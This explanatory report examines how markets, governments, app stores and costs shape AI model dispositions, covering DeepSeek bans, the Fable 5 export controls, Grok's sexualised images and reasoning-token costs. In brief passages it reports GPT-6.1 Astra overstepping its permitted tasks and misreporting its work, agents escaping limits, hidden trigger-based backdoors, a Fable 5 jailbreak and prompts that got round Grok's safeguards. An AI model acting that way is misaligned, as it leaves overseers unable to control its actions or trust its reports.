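A company can make a chatbot cautious without choosing a cautious model. It can write a system prompt that limits the chatbot to questions about deliveries, filter its inputs and outputs, or pass difficult cases to staff. When Microsoft put Fable 5 on Foundry, its platform for building with AI models, it offered its own guardrails on top of Anthropic's. A setup tool asks developers about an AI agent's users, data, tools and actions, then recommends and applies controls.

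| What went wrong | Would a more cautious model have helped? | What the company could add to any model |
|---|---|---|
| Air Canada's chatbot misstated a policy | Only by declining to answer | A check of answers against the official policy |
| DPD's chatbot swore and mocked the firm | Probably | A filter on replies and a narrower system prompt |
| Lawyers filed false citations | If it had admitted uncertainty | A search for each case in a legal database |
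| Confidential data could leave the company | No | A contract and storage under the company's control |

Caution in the model itself still has some value because add-on controls can fail. A determined user can sometimes get round a system prompt, and filters also block harmless requests, as Fable 5's classifiers did. A cautious model may recognise an unusual danger that nobody wrote a rule for.

Customers can add caution to a model much more easily than they can remove it. A bank can put a strict filter around a permissive model, but a biology laboratory can't make a closed model answer questions that its developer trained it to refuse. A permissive model can therefore serve both. A developer who builds in the caution may lose the laboratory as a customer, and the bank doesn't need it built in. So developers who sell to many kinds of business have a reason to keep the model itself fairly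 permissive and offer caution as an optional layer.

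## Does distrust of a model's country of origin limit its spread?

Distrust of China has kept DeepSeek's models off government computers in several countries, but software developers still use Chinese models heavily. Americans trust a chatbot's intentions less when they think it is Chinese, though they rate its competence the same. Most official bans concern where a company stores data rather than how its model behaves, and users can avoid that problem by running a downloaded copy elsewhere.

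### What origin stands in for

Buyers can find out quickly and for free which country a model comes from, but they can't easily check whether it avoids certain political subjects, what happens to their prompts, or whether it has hidden behaviour, such as writing insecure code when a prompt contains a particular phrase. Marketing researchers call the influence of labels such as "Made in Germany" on buyers the country-of-origin effect, and the USC Center on Public Diplomacy has discussed it in connection with AI.

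A model's country of origin is a fairly good guide to how its users' data is handled. According to its privacy policy, DeepSeek stores users' requests and uploaded files on computers in China. Taboga (2026) notes in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* that Chinese laws passed in 2017 and 2021 require companies to cooperate with state intelligence. Origin is a weaker guide to censorship, since DeepSeek's models did not stand out from the American ones in the Oversight Board's tests.

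A model's country of origin is least useful for judging hidden behaviour, because it shows who might have had a motive to plant something but not whether anyone did. Introl's *DeepSeek Bans Spread Across Governments as Security Concerns Mount*, a vendor's blog post, cites research that found hidden code able to send users' data to China Mobile, a state-controlled telecoms company. A model's trained parameters can't send data by themselves, so any such code would have to be in the app or website around the model.

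Buyers who can't check a model for hidden flaws may still be sensible to judge it by its origin. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a buyer puts the chance of a serious hidden flaw at 2% for a Chinese model and 0.5% for an American one. If the flaw would cost a small software company $200,000, origin adds $3,000 to the expected cost of the Chinese model, and a modest saving on token bills outweighs that. If the flaw would cost a defence ministry $1 billion, origin adds $15 million. The ministry could therefore ban the model and the company could buy it, even if they agreed on the chance of a flaw.

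Some people choose a model based on which government might read their prompts. In Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust*, a graduate student in China said she used DeepSeek to keep her information in the country, but complained about her university to ChatGPT so that the Chinese government wouldn't see it.

### The same model under different flags

Researchers can separate the effect of a model's origin from the effect of its behaviour by presenting the same model as the product of different countries. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst did this with 403 American adults in *The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their perceived national origin* (2026). Half read about "DiscoveryAI", from a new American company, and half about "ZhengheAI", from a new Chinese one. Each participant then debated either government surveillance or social media with the chatbot for three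 rounds. Both chatbots were GPT-4o, instructed to argue against the participant's view.

Before the debate, participants trusted the Chinese chatbot's benevolence and integrity slightly less than the other chatbot's, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. They trusted the two chatbots' competence equally. We would expect this if people use origin to guess at a model's dispositions rather than its capabilities.

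The label made no detectable difference to how much the chatbot persuaded people. Participants' average agreement with its side rose from 25 to 36 on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who thought they were talking to a Chinese model moved about as far as the others. Their ratings of its objectivity afterwards didn't differ significantly either.

Liu and colleagues assigned each participant a chatbot, so their experiment doesn't show whether people would have picked the Chinese one. Distrust may matter most when people choose a model, as political preference did in a study by He and colleagues that let people choose between fact-checking bots. Liu and colleagues also excluded people who couldn't remember the chatbot's name or country, and ordinary users may pay less attention to such labels.

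In *One Schema, Two Verdicts* (2026), Edmund Cheng described the same model to people as coming from their own country, a rival power or an international open-source community. He concludes that people judge AI by its geopolitical identity as well as its capabilities, but his summary doesn't give the size of the effect.

Chinese users similarly favour their own country's models. *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (2026), a survey of DeepSeek and ChatGPT users in China, found that DeepSeek's advantage lay mainly in emotional trust, and that users saw only a small difference in technical quality. The two products also behave differently, so origin may not explain the whole gap.

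Some people distrust American models too. In a poll by the research firm Public First, 19% of people outside the United States said they did not trust an American model, according to The Next Web. Respondents trusted models from their own country most, followed by Japanese and then American ones. They tended to see China as the leader in capability, but its models drew both strong trust and strong distrust.

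Many people object to Chinese servers more than to Chinese models. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI users that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis published in August 2025, 71% of American respondents and 87% of those in the European Union were willing to use Chinese models, but more than half would do so only on infrastructure outside China (Jiang, *US and European users open to Chinese AI models like DeepSeek*).

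### The bans on DeepSeek

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and it quickly became known worldwide for rivalling American models at a much lower price. Eight days after the release, Italy's privacy regulator ordered a nationwide block, according to Fortune (2025). Other governments soon took measures of their own, which Reuters lists in *Governments, Regulators Increase Scrutiny of Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek* (Insurance Journal, 2026).

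| Place and date | Who the measure covers | Stated reason | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, January 2025 | Everyone | Too little information about the use of personal data | No reported repeal |
| Taiwan, February 2025 | Public sector and key infrastructure | National security, data reaching China, censorship | No reported repeal |
| Australia, February 2025 | Government devices | Security risk | No reported repeal |
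| South Korea, February 2025 | New downloads by anyone | Breaches of data protection rules | Ended in April 2025 |
| South Korea, February 2025 | Several ministries and the police | Data collection and security | Industry ministry's block was temporary |
| India, February 2025 | Finance ministry staff, who must also avoid ChatGPT | Confidential government documents | Advice to staff; no reported repeal |
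| Germany, June 2025 | Everyone, through Apple's and Google's app stores | Data safety | A request to the stores rather than a ban |
| Czech Republic, July 2025 | Public administration | Data security | No reported repeal |
| Netherlands, by July 2025 | Civil servants | Policy on countries with offensive cyber programmes | No reported repeal |
| United States, July 2026 | 102 federal civilian agencies | Servers in China and possible access by Chinese authorities | In force |

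Only Taiwan cites censorship, the one concern in the table about what the model writes. The other reasons are mostly about the state behind the company or how the company handles data. Some of the measures would probably have applied to an American company with the same practices. India's advice also named ChatGPT, and Italy briefly blocked ChatGPT in 2023, according to The News International's *What's going on with DeepSeek bans*. The Dutch reason is different because DeepSeek could not satisfy it by changing its privacy policy.

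South Korea's suspension of DeepSeek shows that even a measure aimed at the whole public can be limited. The app disappeared from the country's app stores in mid-February, after DeepSeek admitted that it had failed to take account of some data protection rules. Fortune reported at the time that people who had already downloaded the app could keep using it, and new users could get it again about ten weeks later.

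The American order dates from late July 2026, but the Department of Homeland Security did not publish it until 19 October. It tells civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products, and other companies' products that use DeepSeek, and to remove them from their systems, according to Boston 25 News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems*. DeepSeek probably lost almost no users directly, since there was no public sign that any of the agencies was using it in working systems, according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026).

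The order could have a larger effect on private companies. A software firm that sells to agencies now has to keep DeepSeek out of those products, and may drop it everywhere to avoid maintaining two versions. In The Star's *Washington's DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026), experts said the ban might influence software firms' and cloud providers' choices. But agencies would have to learn which products use DeepSeek, and customers of a finished application usually can't see which model runs inside it, so distrust of the model's origin can't affect their choice unless the seller discloses it.

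Companies with no federal customers remain free to use DeepSeek. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bill in Congress that had not passed by August 2026, would also have covered only federal agencies. *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, cites experts who expect the American ban to raise costs without curbing Chinese models' reach. That conclusion is plausible for models that anyone can download, though the newspaper has an obvious interest in it.

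### Using the model without its maker

DeepSeek publishes the weights, or trained parameters, of its main models. A company can run them on its own computers or through an American cloud provider without sending its prompts to DeepSeek. This removes some reasons for distrust but not others.

| Concern | DeepSeek's own app or API | The same weights on other servers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts stored in China | Yes | No |
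| Filters that DeepSeek runs outside the model | Possible | No |
| Refusals or slant learned in training | Possible | Possible, unless somebody retrains the model |
| Hidden behaviour learned in training | Possible | Possible |
| DeepSeek can change or withdraw the model | Yes | No |

Running the model on other servers therefore addresses the reason most governments gave, and the remaining concerns are mainly about how the model tends to behave. Taboga argues that regulators should treat remote services differently from copies that run locally, while still testing the weights for embedded risks. The American order seems not to make this distinction, because it covers other companies' products developed using DeepSeek.

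Not everyone can run a large model themselves, because it takes specialised chips and skilled staff. Most consumers will use the maker's app. Taboga adds that banks, hospitals and public bodies need a supplier who accepts legal responsibility, and a downloaded file doesn't come with one. An American host can supply a contract, though it may not accept liability for a flaw caused by DeepSeek's training.

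Censorship may deter few of the developers who use downloaded models. A programmer who asks a model to fix a database query is unlikely to run into a forbidden subject. E in the exposure formula is therefore small for censorship, and even a strong dislike of it would reduce the model's share among programmers only slightly. R1 also soon rivalled ChatGPT, although the China scholar Xu Chenggang had predicted that censorship would stop Chinese models from approaching its level, as ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* recalls.

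### What developers used

The best public data on developers' choices come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes their requests to hundreds of models. Taboga estimated its weekly traffic in trillions of tokens. The American figures cover the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, whose weights are private.

| Week beginning | Four US laboratories' closed models | All other models | US laboratories' share |
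|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 4.61 | 2.88 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 13.19 | 44.81 | 23% |

The four laboratories' traffic nearly tripled between January and July 2026, but they lost most of their share because traffic to all other models grew more than fifteenfold. Another study, which Taboga cites, found that closed models took about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens between May and September 2025. That figure counts every company's closed models, so it isn't directly comparable with the 23%.

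"All other models" includes American open-weight models as well as Chinese ones. *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (Asplund, 2026) estimates that Chinese open models alone made up more than half of OpenRouter's use by the summer, after growing rapidly since March. The July week in Taboga's data began four days after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, so some of the traffic may have come from developers trying it.

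Most of the bans were in place before this growth began, so they didn't prevent it. They may still have slowed it, since we can't see how fast Chinese models would have grown without distrust. Many Chinese models were also much cheaper, which gave developers a strong reason to overlook their origin. Taboga cites a report that the start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

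OpenRouter's data probably understate the effect of distrust, because its customers can change models easily and the organisations most worried about China tend to buy elsewhere. The data don't include banks that contract directly with OpenAI, for example, or people who use the ChatGPT app. According to a16z, a venture capital firm that studied OpenRouter's traffic, OpenRouter handled just over a trillion tokens a day in late 2025, compared with about 8.6 trillion a day through OpenAI's own API that October. SUFE's *How China overtook the US in AI token usage* reports that Google's Gemini handled about 14 trillion a day through APIs in the last quarter of that year. Even OpenRouter's July 2026 total of 58 trillion a week is 8.3 trillion a day, roughly what OpenAI's API handled nine months earlier.

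Token counts also exaggerate how much money moved. Asplund estimates that OpenRouter's revenue per token fell by about 60% as cheap Chinese models grew.

### When a government restricts its own country's models

A model's origin can limit its spread even if customers trust it, because the developer's government may stop the company from supplying foreigners. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to that model and to Mythos 5, a related model for selected organisations. The order applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees.

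Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that evening, including Americans, to make sure it complied, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

The government cited national security but, Anthropic says, gave no details in its letter. Anthropic understood the concern to be a jailbreak of Fable 5 that involved asking the model to read a particular set of code and fix its flaws. It argued that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find them. According to MLex (2026), Anthropic later said the government had acted on a report by Amazon researchers. RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, gives a more serious account, in which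 the jailbreak gave access to Mythos 5 and the White House worried that China might obtain the model. Anthropic had a commercial reason to play down the problem, and the government's evidence isn't public.

The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, in a letter quoted by Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic began restoring access to Fable 5 the next day, but the government at first cleared Mythos 5 only for organisations in the United States.

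It is unclear whether the interruption drove foreign customers to other suppliers. They could use Claude Opus 4.8 in the meantime, and Anthropic's revenue kept growing that summer. Asplund dates the start of the Chinese models' surge on OpenRouter to March, before the interruption, so the interruption cannot explain how the surge began.

Foreign buyers have a new reason to prefer models whose weights they can download. Three months before the order, Grogan (2026) argued in an opinion paper, *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, that a government with a model's weights doesn't depend on a vendor that could withdraw access. A German company choosing between Fable 5 and a downloaded Chinese model now has to weigh the risk of suddenly losing access to Fable 5 against the risk of a hidden flaw in the Chinese model.

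Foreign users may lose the option of running the best Chinese models on their own machines. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that in October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce proposed export limits that could restrict the overseas deployment of "world-leading" models. Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese publishers of open-weight models, has since released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without its weights. If other Chinese developers do the same, foreigners who want their best models will have to send prompts to the developers' servers, and the data concerns behind most of the bans will apply again.

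## When do app stores, platforms and developers keep a model off the market?

Companies that control access to a model usually make its developer change it and seldom remove it. In January 2026 Apple threatened to take Grok out of its App Store because people were using it to make sexualised pictures of real women and children, but Grok stayed after xAI tightened its controls. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is a clearer case of a model kept off the market, because OpenAI itself decided not to release it to the public on account of its dispositions.

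### One decision for many users

A gatekeeper is a company that decides whether other people can get a model. It can cut off everyone who gets the model through it, including people who like the model, whereas a dissatisfied buyer only stops their own use. The loss is smaller if users can reach the model another way, such as through a website.

A rare behaviour can matter much more to a store or platform than to an individual user. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model produces something seriously harmful once in 10 million replies. Someone who sends it 1,000 requests a year has a one in 10,000 chance of seeing such a reply that year, so the risk will hardly affect her choice. A store that supplies the model to 5 million people like her can expect 500 cases a year, and any of them could end up in the news or in court.

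Gatekeepers also matter when the harmful behaviour pleases the user. Someone who asks for a fake nude picture of a classmate would choose a model that makes it, even though the picture harms the classmate. Any pressure against such a model therefore has to come from a gatekeeper, a regulator or a court.

### The developer's own decision

OpenAI had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its programming assistant, Codex, in October 2026, but shelved the release in late September. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that, in the company's own tests, the model could go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back and did not always report accurately what it had done.

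Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had improved in another respect, as it was less prone to "model laziness", which means stopping before a task is finished. The two changes may be connected, because a model that pushes harder through obstacles may also push through limits the user wanted it to respect. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described this as a trade-off. Persistence, like caution, therefore seems to be a trait that can be too weak or too strong.

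The decision probably didn't much reduce existing use of OpenAI's models, since customers still had GPT-6 Astra, released only weeks earlier. But OpenAI lost any extra use that a more persistent model would have attracted. It gave no new release date, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, but planned to keep refining the underlying model, so a revised version could still appear.

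All of this comes from OpenAI's account of its own tests. Safety may not have been the only reason, since OpenAI was under scrutiny for earlier incidents in which its agents escaped their limits, and business customers would not want an agent that misreports its work.

The Price equation doesn't capture a decision to keep a model off the market, because a model without users has no weight in the average. Anyone who studies only released models will miss the dispositions that developers screen out before release.

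### Cloud marketplaces

Cloud providers such as Microsoft and Amazon sell access to other companies' models and can refuse to list one. They can also list a model with their own filters, as Microsoft did with Claude Fable 5, so they have less need to exclude one over its behaviour.

A company can offer a model on one of its platforms and keep the developer's app off another. Microsoft began offering DeepSeek's R1 on its cloud service in January 2025. That May its president, Brad Smith, told US senators that Microsoft had kept DeepSeek's own app out of its app store because of concerns about data and Chinese propaganda.

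### What the app stores forbid

Apple reviews every app before it goes on sale, and its *App Review Guidelines* prohibit "overtly sexual or pornographic material". Apps that carry users' content must filter objectionable material and let people report it and block abusive users. Apple also reserves the right to reject anything it believes is "over the line".

Under its Play store policy on AI, Google holds developers responsible for what their generative apps produce, and lists nonconsensual sexual deepfakes as an example of a violation. A separate rule bars apps that claim to undress people, even if the developer labels them as a prank. The AI policy does not cover apps that host AI-generated content but cannot create it.

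These rules apply to apps, and a model reaches the store only as part of one. A developer whose model will edit photos to undress people can therefore comply by filtering requests and images in the app. The rules then reduce the harm without reducing the model's market share.

### Grok's pictures, January 2026

Around the turn of the year, many people on X asked Grok to alter photographs of real people to show them undressed or in sexual poses. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days.

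On 9 January three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Ben Ray Luján and Edward Markey, asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok until the violations stopped. They argued that inaction would undermine the companies' claims, in public and in court, that their stores are safer than downloading apps directly (Senator Wyden's office, *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*). Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok that month and restored access by early February, after X set out new safeguards.

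Apple stayed silent in public but had already acted in private. It described the steps in a letter to the senators, which The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* dates to 30 January and which NBC News obtained in April:

1. Apple found that both X and Grok violated its guidelines, and told their developers to submit plans for better moderation.
2. xAI submitted an updated Grok, and Apple rejected it because "the changes didn't go far enough".
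3. Apple reviewed new versions of both apps. It decided that X had substantially fixed its problems, but it rejected Grok again and warned that it could remove the app.
4. After further changes, Apple approved Grok.

Shivam's *Apple warned Musk's xAI of removing Grok from App Store* reports that xAI limited access to Grok's image tools and restricted edits of real people during these weeks. Governments were also pressing xAI, so the changes can't be credited to Apple alone. Apple's threat to remove Grok probably put more pressure on xAI than holding back updates did, because Grok makes its pictures on xAI's servers and installed versions kept working without the updates. In April, iDrop News' *The Grok-Apple Standoff* reported that Google had not published any reply to the senators.

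MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026) reports that after the changes, far fewer of these pictures seemed to be appearing on X by April, but some users had found new prompts that got round the safeguards. NBC's journalists documented dozens of cases in a month. Sherman's *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (2026) reports that Grok was still in both stores in December. By then Virginia and Oregon had sued SpaceX, which owns xAI, over sexualised images.

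The effect on Grok's use is harder to establish. Apptopia's estimate that Grok had 15.2% of chatbot app use dates from January 2026, the month of the scandal, so it can't show what followed. Apple never removed the app, so users lost a feature but could still use Grok. Any fall in use that Apple caused would have come from people who wanted the old image tools, and the publicity may have brought in new users. Researchers could compare Grok's use in Indonesia and Malaysia, after access returned, with its use in similar countries that never blocked it.

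Both stores later made their demands more explicit. In June 2026 Apple warned that it could remove apps whose developers have no plan for fixing content violations, as MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026) reports. It had demanded such a plan from xAI in January. In October it added non-consensual intimate imagery, including AI-generated pictures, to the content that apps must proactively prevent. It also spelled out its ban on apps that show reviewers a harmless version and add the forbidden features later, according to Apple's *Siri AI is now open to all developers* and the notices published below it.

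Google's change makes the underlying model's own tendencies matter more. Aquino (2026), in *Ensuring Safety in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, explains that Google tests generative apps repeatedly after approval, and asks developers to keep evidence that the models they use reject requests for explicit edits. A model that already refuses such requests saves a developer work and delay. But Aquino advises developers not to rely only on a model's own filters, so a developer who prefers a permissive model can still pass review by adding controls.

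### Companion apps and age limits

Companion apps let people have long, often romantic, conversations with invented characters. In November 2026 Apple removed one of them, Talkie, made by the Chinese company MiniMax, from its store worldwide. Singh (2026) reports in *Apple removes Chinese AI chatbot from App Store over child safety concerns* that ABC News and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism had found Talkie's characters sending sexually inappropriate messages to children. Talkie had about 11 million monthly users across its app and website.

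After Apple removed Talkie from the App Store worldwide, the app remained on Google Play and the web, and copies already on iPhones kept working (Faisal, 2026, *Apple Pulls MiniMax's Talkie From the App Store After Child-Safety Investigation*). The removal mainly stops new users from installing the app on iPhones, so its effect should grow as existing users leave or change phones.

MiniMax has far more to lose from an app store's decision than Anthropic had from losing its small government contracts. Talkie and its Chinese version, Xingye, brought in more than 60% of MiniMax's income in 2024, although Talkie's removal didn't affect Xingye's business in China.

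Age limits are a milder restriction, because adults can still use the product. Apple now gives an 18+ rating to any app with a virtual companion that engages users in sexual or romantic content, and all developers must declare such features by 12 January 2027. A rating does little unless somebody checks users' ages. Talkie already had an 18+ rating, but it let users state their own age.

Character.AI, an American companion service facing lawsuits over its chatbots' conversations with minors, first limited under-18s to two hours of open-ended chat a day, then barred them from it entirely from 25 November 2025. The company had about 20 million monthly users and said that fewer than 10% were minors, so it would have lost at most 2 million users if every minor had left.

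That ceiling could be too low, because some children claim to be adults, though they would leave only if the company detected them. Time spent on the service could also fall by more than a tenth if teenagers chat for longer than adults. Counting all users before and after the ban would mix its effect with everything else that changed that winter. Comparing 17-year-olds with 18-year-olds would be more informative, since the ban covered only the younger group.

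Singh reports that in January 2026 OpenAI began predicting which ChatGPT accounts belong to minors and limiting sexual and romantic role-play for them. China's rules of July 2026 prohibit companion apps from offering minors intimate relationships. ByteDance and Alibaba responded by switching off their humanlike agents for adults as well as minors, because they found it simpler to withdraw the feature.

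### Operating systems and messaging services

The maker of an operating system can decide which assistant people find on their phones. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Apple's next generation of models, including those behind a new Siri, would be based on Gemini. Apple said it chose Gemini for its capability. Other companies' apps can now connect to Siri, but Apple has not yet published the usage policies for them.

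An operating system can also limit what a model can do, however the model tends to behave. Apple plans stricter controls on Full Disk Access, a setting that lets a Mac app read nearly everything on the computer, and cites the growing autonomy of AI agents as a reason. Such controls reduce the harm an agent can do if it exceeds its instructions, so users have less reason to avoid it.

Platforms can exclude models for reasons unrelated to behaviour. From 15 January 2026, Meta barred general-purpose chatbots, however they behaved, from the business tools of its messaging app WhatsApp, but kept its own assistant on the app. OpenAI had to withdraw ChatGPT, which it said more than 50 million people had used on WhatsApp. Meta made exceptions for Italy and Brazil after competition regulators intervened.

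### Payment companies

Payment companies can cut off a developer's income while its product stays available. In May 2025 Civitai, a website where people share image-generating models, lost its card payment processor over sexual material. The same month it banned content that depicts real people. App stores don't review the models on Civitai, but the site was still exposed to pressure over payments. Anyone who had already downloaded a model could keep using it.

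Aquino writes that apps Google removes from its store for non-consensual imagery also lose access to payments and advertising across Google's services. In August 2025, 47 American attorneys general urged financial and technology companies to act against such material, according to Sherman.

Cutting off a service's payments should reduce its revenue more than its use. A free service can keep running without card payments, at least for a while, and a subscription service may switch to another payment processor.

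### Do the stores go easier on large developers?

heise online's *Grok allegedly close to App Store expulsion* raises the suspicion that Apple and Google treat rich, popular companies gently. The senators made a similar complaint, pointing out that both companies had quickly removed apps for reporting immigration enforcement after pressure from the Department of Homeland Security.

| Product | Complaint | Gatekeeper's decision | What users kept |
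|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Exceeded its authorised scope and misreported its work | OpenAI shelved it before release | GPT-6 Astra |
| Grok | Sexualised images of real people | Apple rejected updates, threatened removal, then approved a new version | The whole app, with tighter image tools |
| Talkie | Sexual content, including messages to children | Apple removed it worldwide | Google Play, the website and installed copies |
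| Tea and TeaOnHer, where people review dates | Poor moderation and leaked personal data | Apple removed both | Google Play |

Apple also warned the smaller developers of Tea and TeaOnHer, two apps that are not chatbots. NDTV Profit's *Apple Removes Tea And TeaOnHer Apps Over Privacy Issues And User Complaints* reports that Apple contacted both developers before removing the apps in October 2025, and that they did not resolve the problems. xAI did make changes, and this, rather than favouritism, could explain why Grok stayed in the store. Removing the two apps had limited effect on demand, since an imitation called TeaOnHer and Him rose from 90th to 27th in the app charts.

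App stores have a financial reason to be lenient, because they take a commission on what users pay. Sherman, who campaigns against apps that can make fake nudes, cites an estimate that Apple and Google earned $3.9 billion from such apps, including Grok. At the standard 30% commission, users would have had to spend $13 billion, so the estimate may be closer to total user spending than to the stores' share. It may also include Grok subscriptions that had nothing to do with pictures.

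Most of what a general assistant does is harmless, so removing Grok would inconvenience many people who never used it to undress anyone. This is a more respectable reason why its size could have helped it. An app built only to undress people has almost no other use, and *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* (Pal, 2026) reports that Apple removed several of them in July 2026, after legal action. This reasoning still gives large developers more time to fix a violation than small ones.

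To settle whether a developer's size affects enforcement, researchers would need to know how long apps of different sizes had between the first warning and removal for the same violation. In its April *Letter to Apple re Nudify Apps* (2026), Senator Ossoff's office asked Apple how many nudify apps it had found and how many it had acted against. Those numbers would show how often Apple enforces its rules, but not whether it treats large and small developers differently.

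## Do wordy or slow-thinking models lose customers on cost?

Developers who pay by the token seem to buy more when prices fall, but there is little evidence that they abandon a good model because it is wordy or slow. They can keep it for hard tasks and send the easy ones to something cheaper. People with a flat subscription don't see the cost of each answer, but they do notice the wait. According to one report, long waits caused a fall in daily use of ChatGPT.

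### What an answer costs

A disposition to write at length has a price because developers pay for every token a model writes. Many recent models also reason before they answer, and the user sees little or none of this text. The cost of a request is

cost = T_in · p_in + (T_visible + T_reasoning) · p_out

T_in is the number of tokens in the prompt, T_visible the number in the answer, and T_reasoning the number in the hidden reasoning. p_in and p_out are the prices per input and output token. *Artificial Effort* (2026) uses the same formula, and *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Google charge for reasoning at the output rate.

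Suppose output tokens, including reasoning, cost $10 per million. A 400-token answer costs $0.004. A 1,200-token answer that follows 4,000 reasoning tokens costs $0.052, which is thirteen times as much for an answer three times as long.

The cost gap narrows when the prompt is long. On OpenRouter, the average request in late 2025 had more than 6,000 tokens of input and about 400 of output, including reasoning, according to a16z. If input costs $2 per million tokens, a 6,000-token prompt adds $0.012 to either answer, and the wordy answer costs four times as much as the short one instead of thirteen times. Wordiness therefore matters most for short questions that lead to long reasoning, such as a maths problem, and least for questions about a long document.

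A model's cost depends on how many tokens it uses as well as its list price. A model that charges $10 per million tokens and uses 5,200 on a task costs more than one that charges $25 and uses 1,500. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) cites work by Chen and colleagues in which list prices put models in the wrong order of actual cost in about a third of 336 comparisons.

### What current models spend

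In July 2026 Moon gave three models, all at their default settings, the 30 problems from that year's AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Claude Sonnet 5 answered each problem five times, and the other two models answered each problem once.

| Model | Correct answers | Average cost per answer | Most expensive answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 28 of 30 | $0.023 | $0.089 |
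| Claude Sonnet 5 | 137 of 150 | $0.070 | $0.533 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 30 of 30 | $0.216 | $1.989 |

Fable 5 cost nine times as much as Terra and solved two more problems, so each extra correct answer cost about $2.90. Fable 5 is worth the extra money to a buyer who would lose more than that from a wrong answer. But the test had only 30 problems, so the two-problem difference could be chance.

Part of the cost difference comes from default settings, since Terra defaults to medium reasoning effort and both Claude models default to high. Buyers can turn the effort down, but they can't switch Fable 5's reasoning off completely. The model's cost is also hard to predict, since its most expensive answer cost 19 times as much as its median one.

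The cost of an answer depends on how much the model writes and the price per token, and price can matter more. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that models typically generated 5,000 to 30,000 tokens per question on hard tests of science, mathematics and programming. Their prices ranged from $0.18 per million output tokens for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to $3.00 for Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. At those prices, 30,000 tokens from gpt-oss-120b cost about half a cent, less than the 1.5 cents for 5,000 tokens from Gemini.

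A model can also become much wordier from one version to the next. In *Physical Reasoning in Large Language Models is Shaped by Human Language* (2026), Qwen 3.8 27B wrote 8.6 million characters of reasoning on a set of tests where Qwen 3.6 27B wrote 2.1 million. A developer who upgraded at the same price per token would have paid for about four times as much reasoning.

### The pull towards longer answers

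People who compare answers side by side tend to prefer the longer one, but the size of the preference varies. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that winning answers to clinical cases were systematically longer, and that higher preference scores went with worse safety ratings. The difference in length was much smaller in the data behind *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), where chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website for comparing chatbots, warns that slow answers may also lose votes regardless of content.

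A longer answer can win because it contains more information or simply because it looks thorough. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested these explanations separately in AI models that grade other models' answers. At least three of the five judges preferred a padded answer to the original, while Claude leaned slightly towards the original. These judges nearly always recognised when a longer answer was more complete.

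Biases like this can make models wordier without any customer asking for it. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes earlier research in which reward models learned to score longer replies higher even when the extra text didn't help. A model trained on those scores will tend to write more. People who vote in side-by-side comparisons usually don't pay for the extra tokens, so their votes are a poor guide to how long paying customers want replies to be.

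Hidden reasoning is easier to justify, because it often makes answers more accurate. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o1, the first widely used reasoning model, raised the top score on a general index of model ability by about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.

The benefit of reasoning depends on the task. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026) switched off reasoning in six models that were searching for relevant documents. Four did as well or better while generating 54% to 96% fewer tokens, and the other two, both Qwen models, did worse. In the study of automated scoring, GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning cost $0.27 per 1,000 calls and scored about 0.75 on κ, a measure of agreement that discounts chance. Gemini 3 Flash Preview with medium reasoning cost $2.81 and scored 0.78. Some buyers would pay ten times as much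 for that gain, but many wouldn't.

### A simulated market

Pilgrim and colleagues used simulated markets of 20 agents to test what happens if cost decides which models survive. The agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

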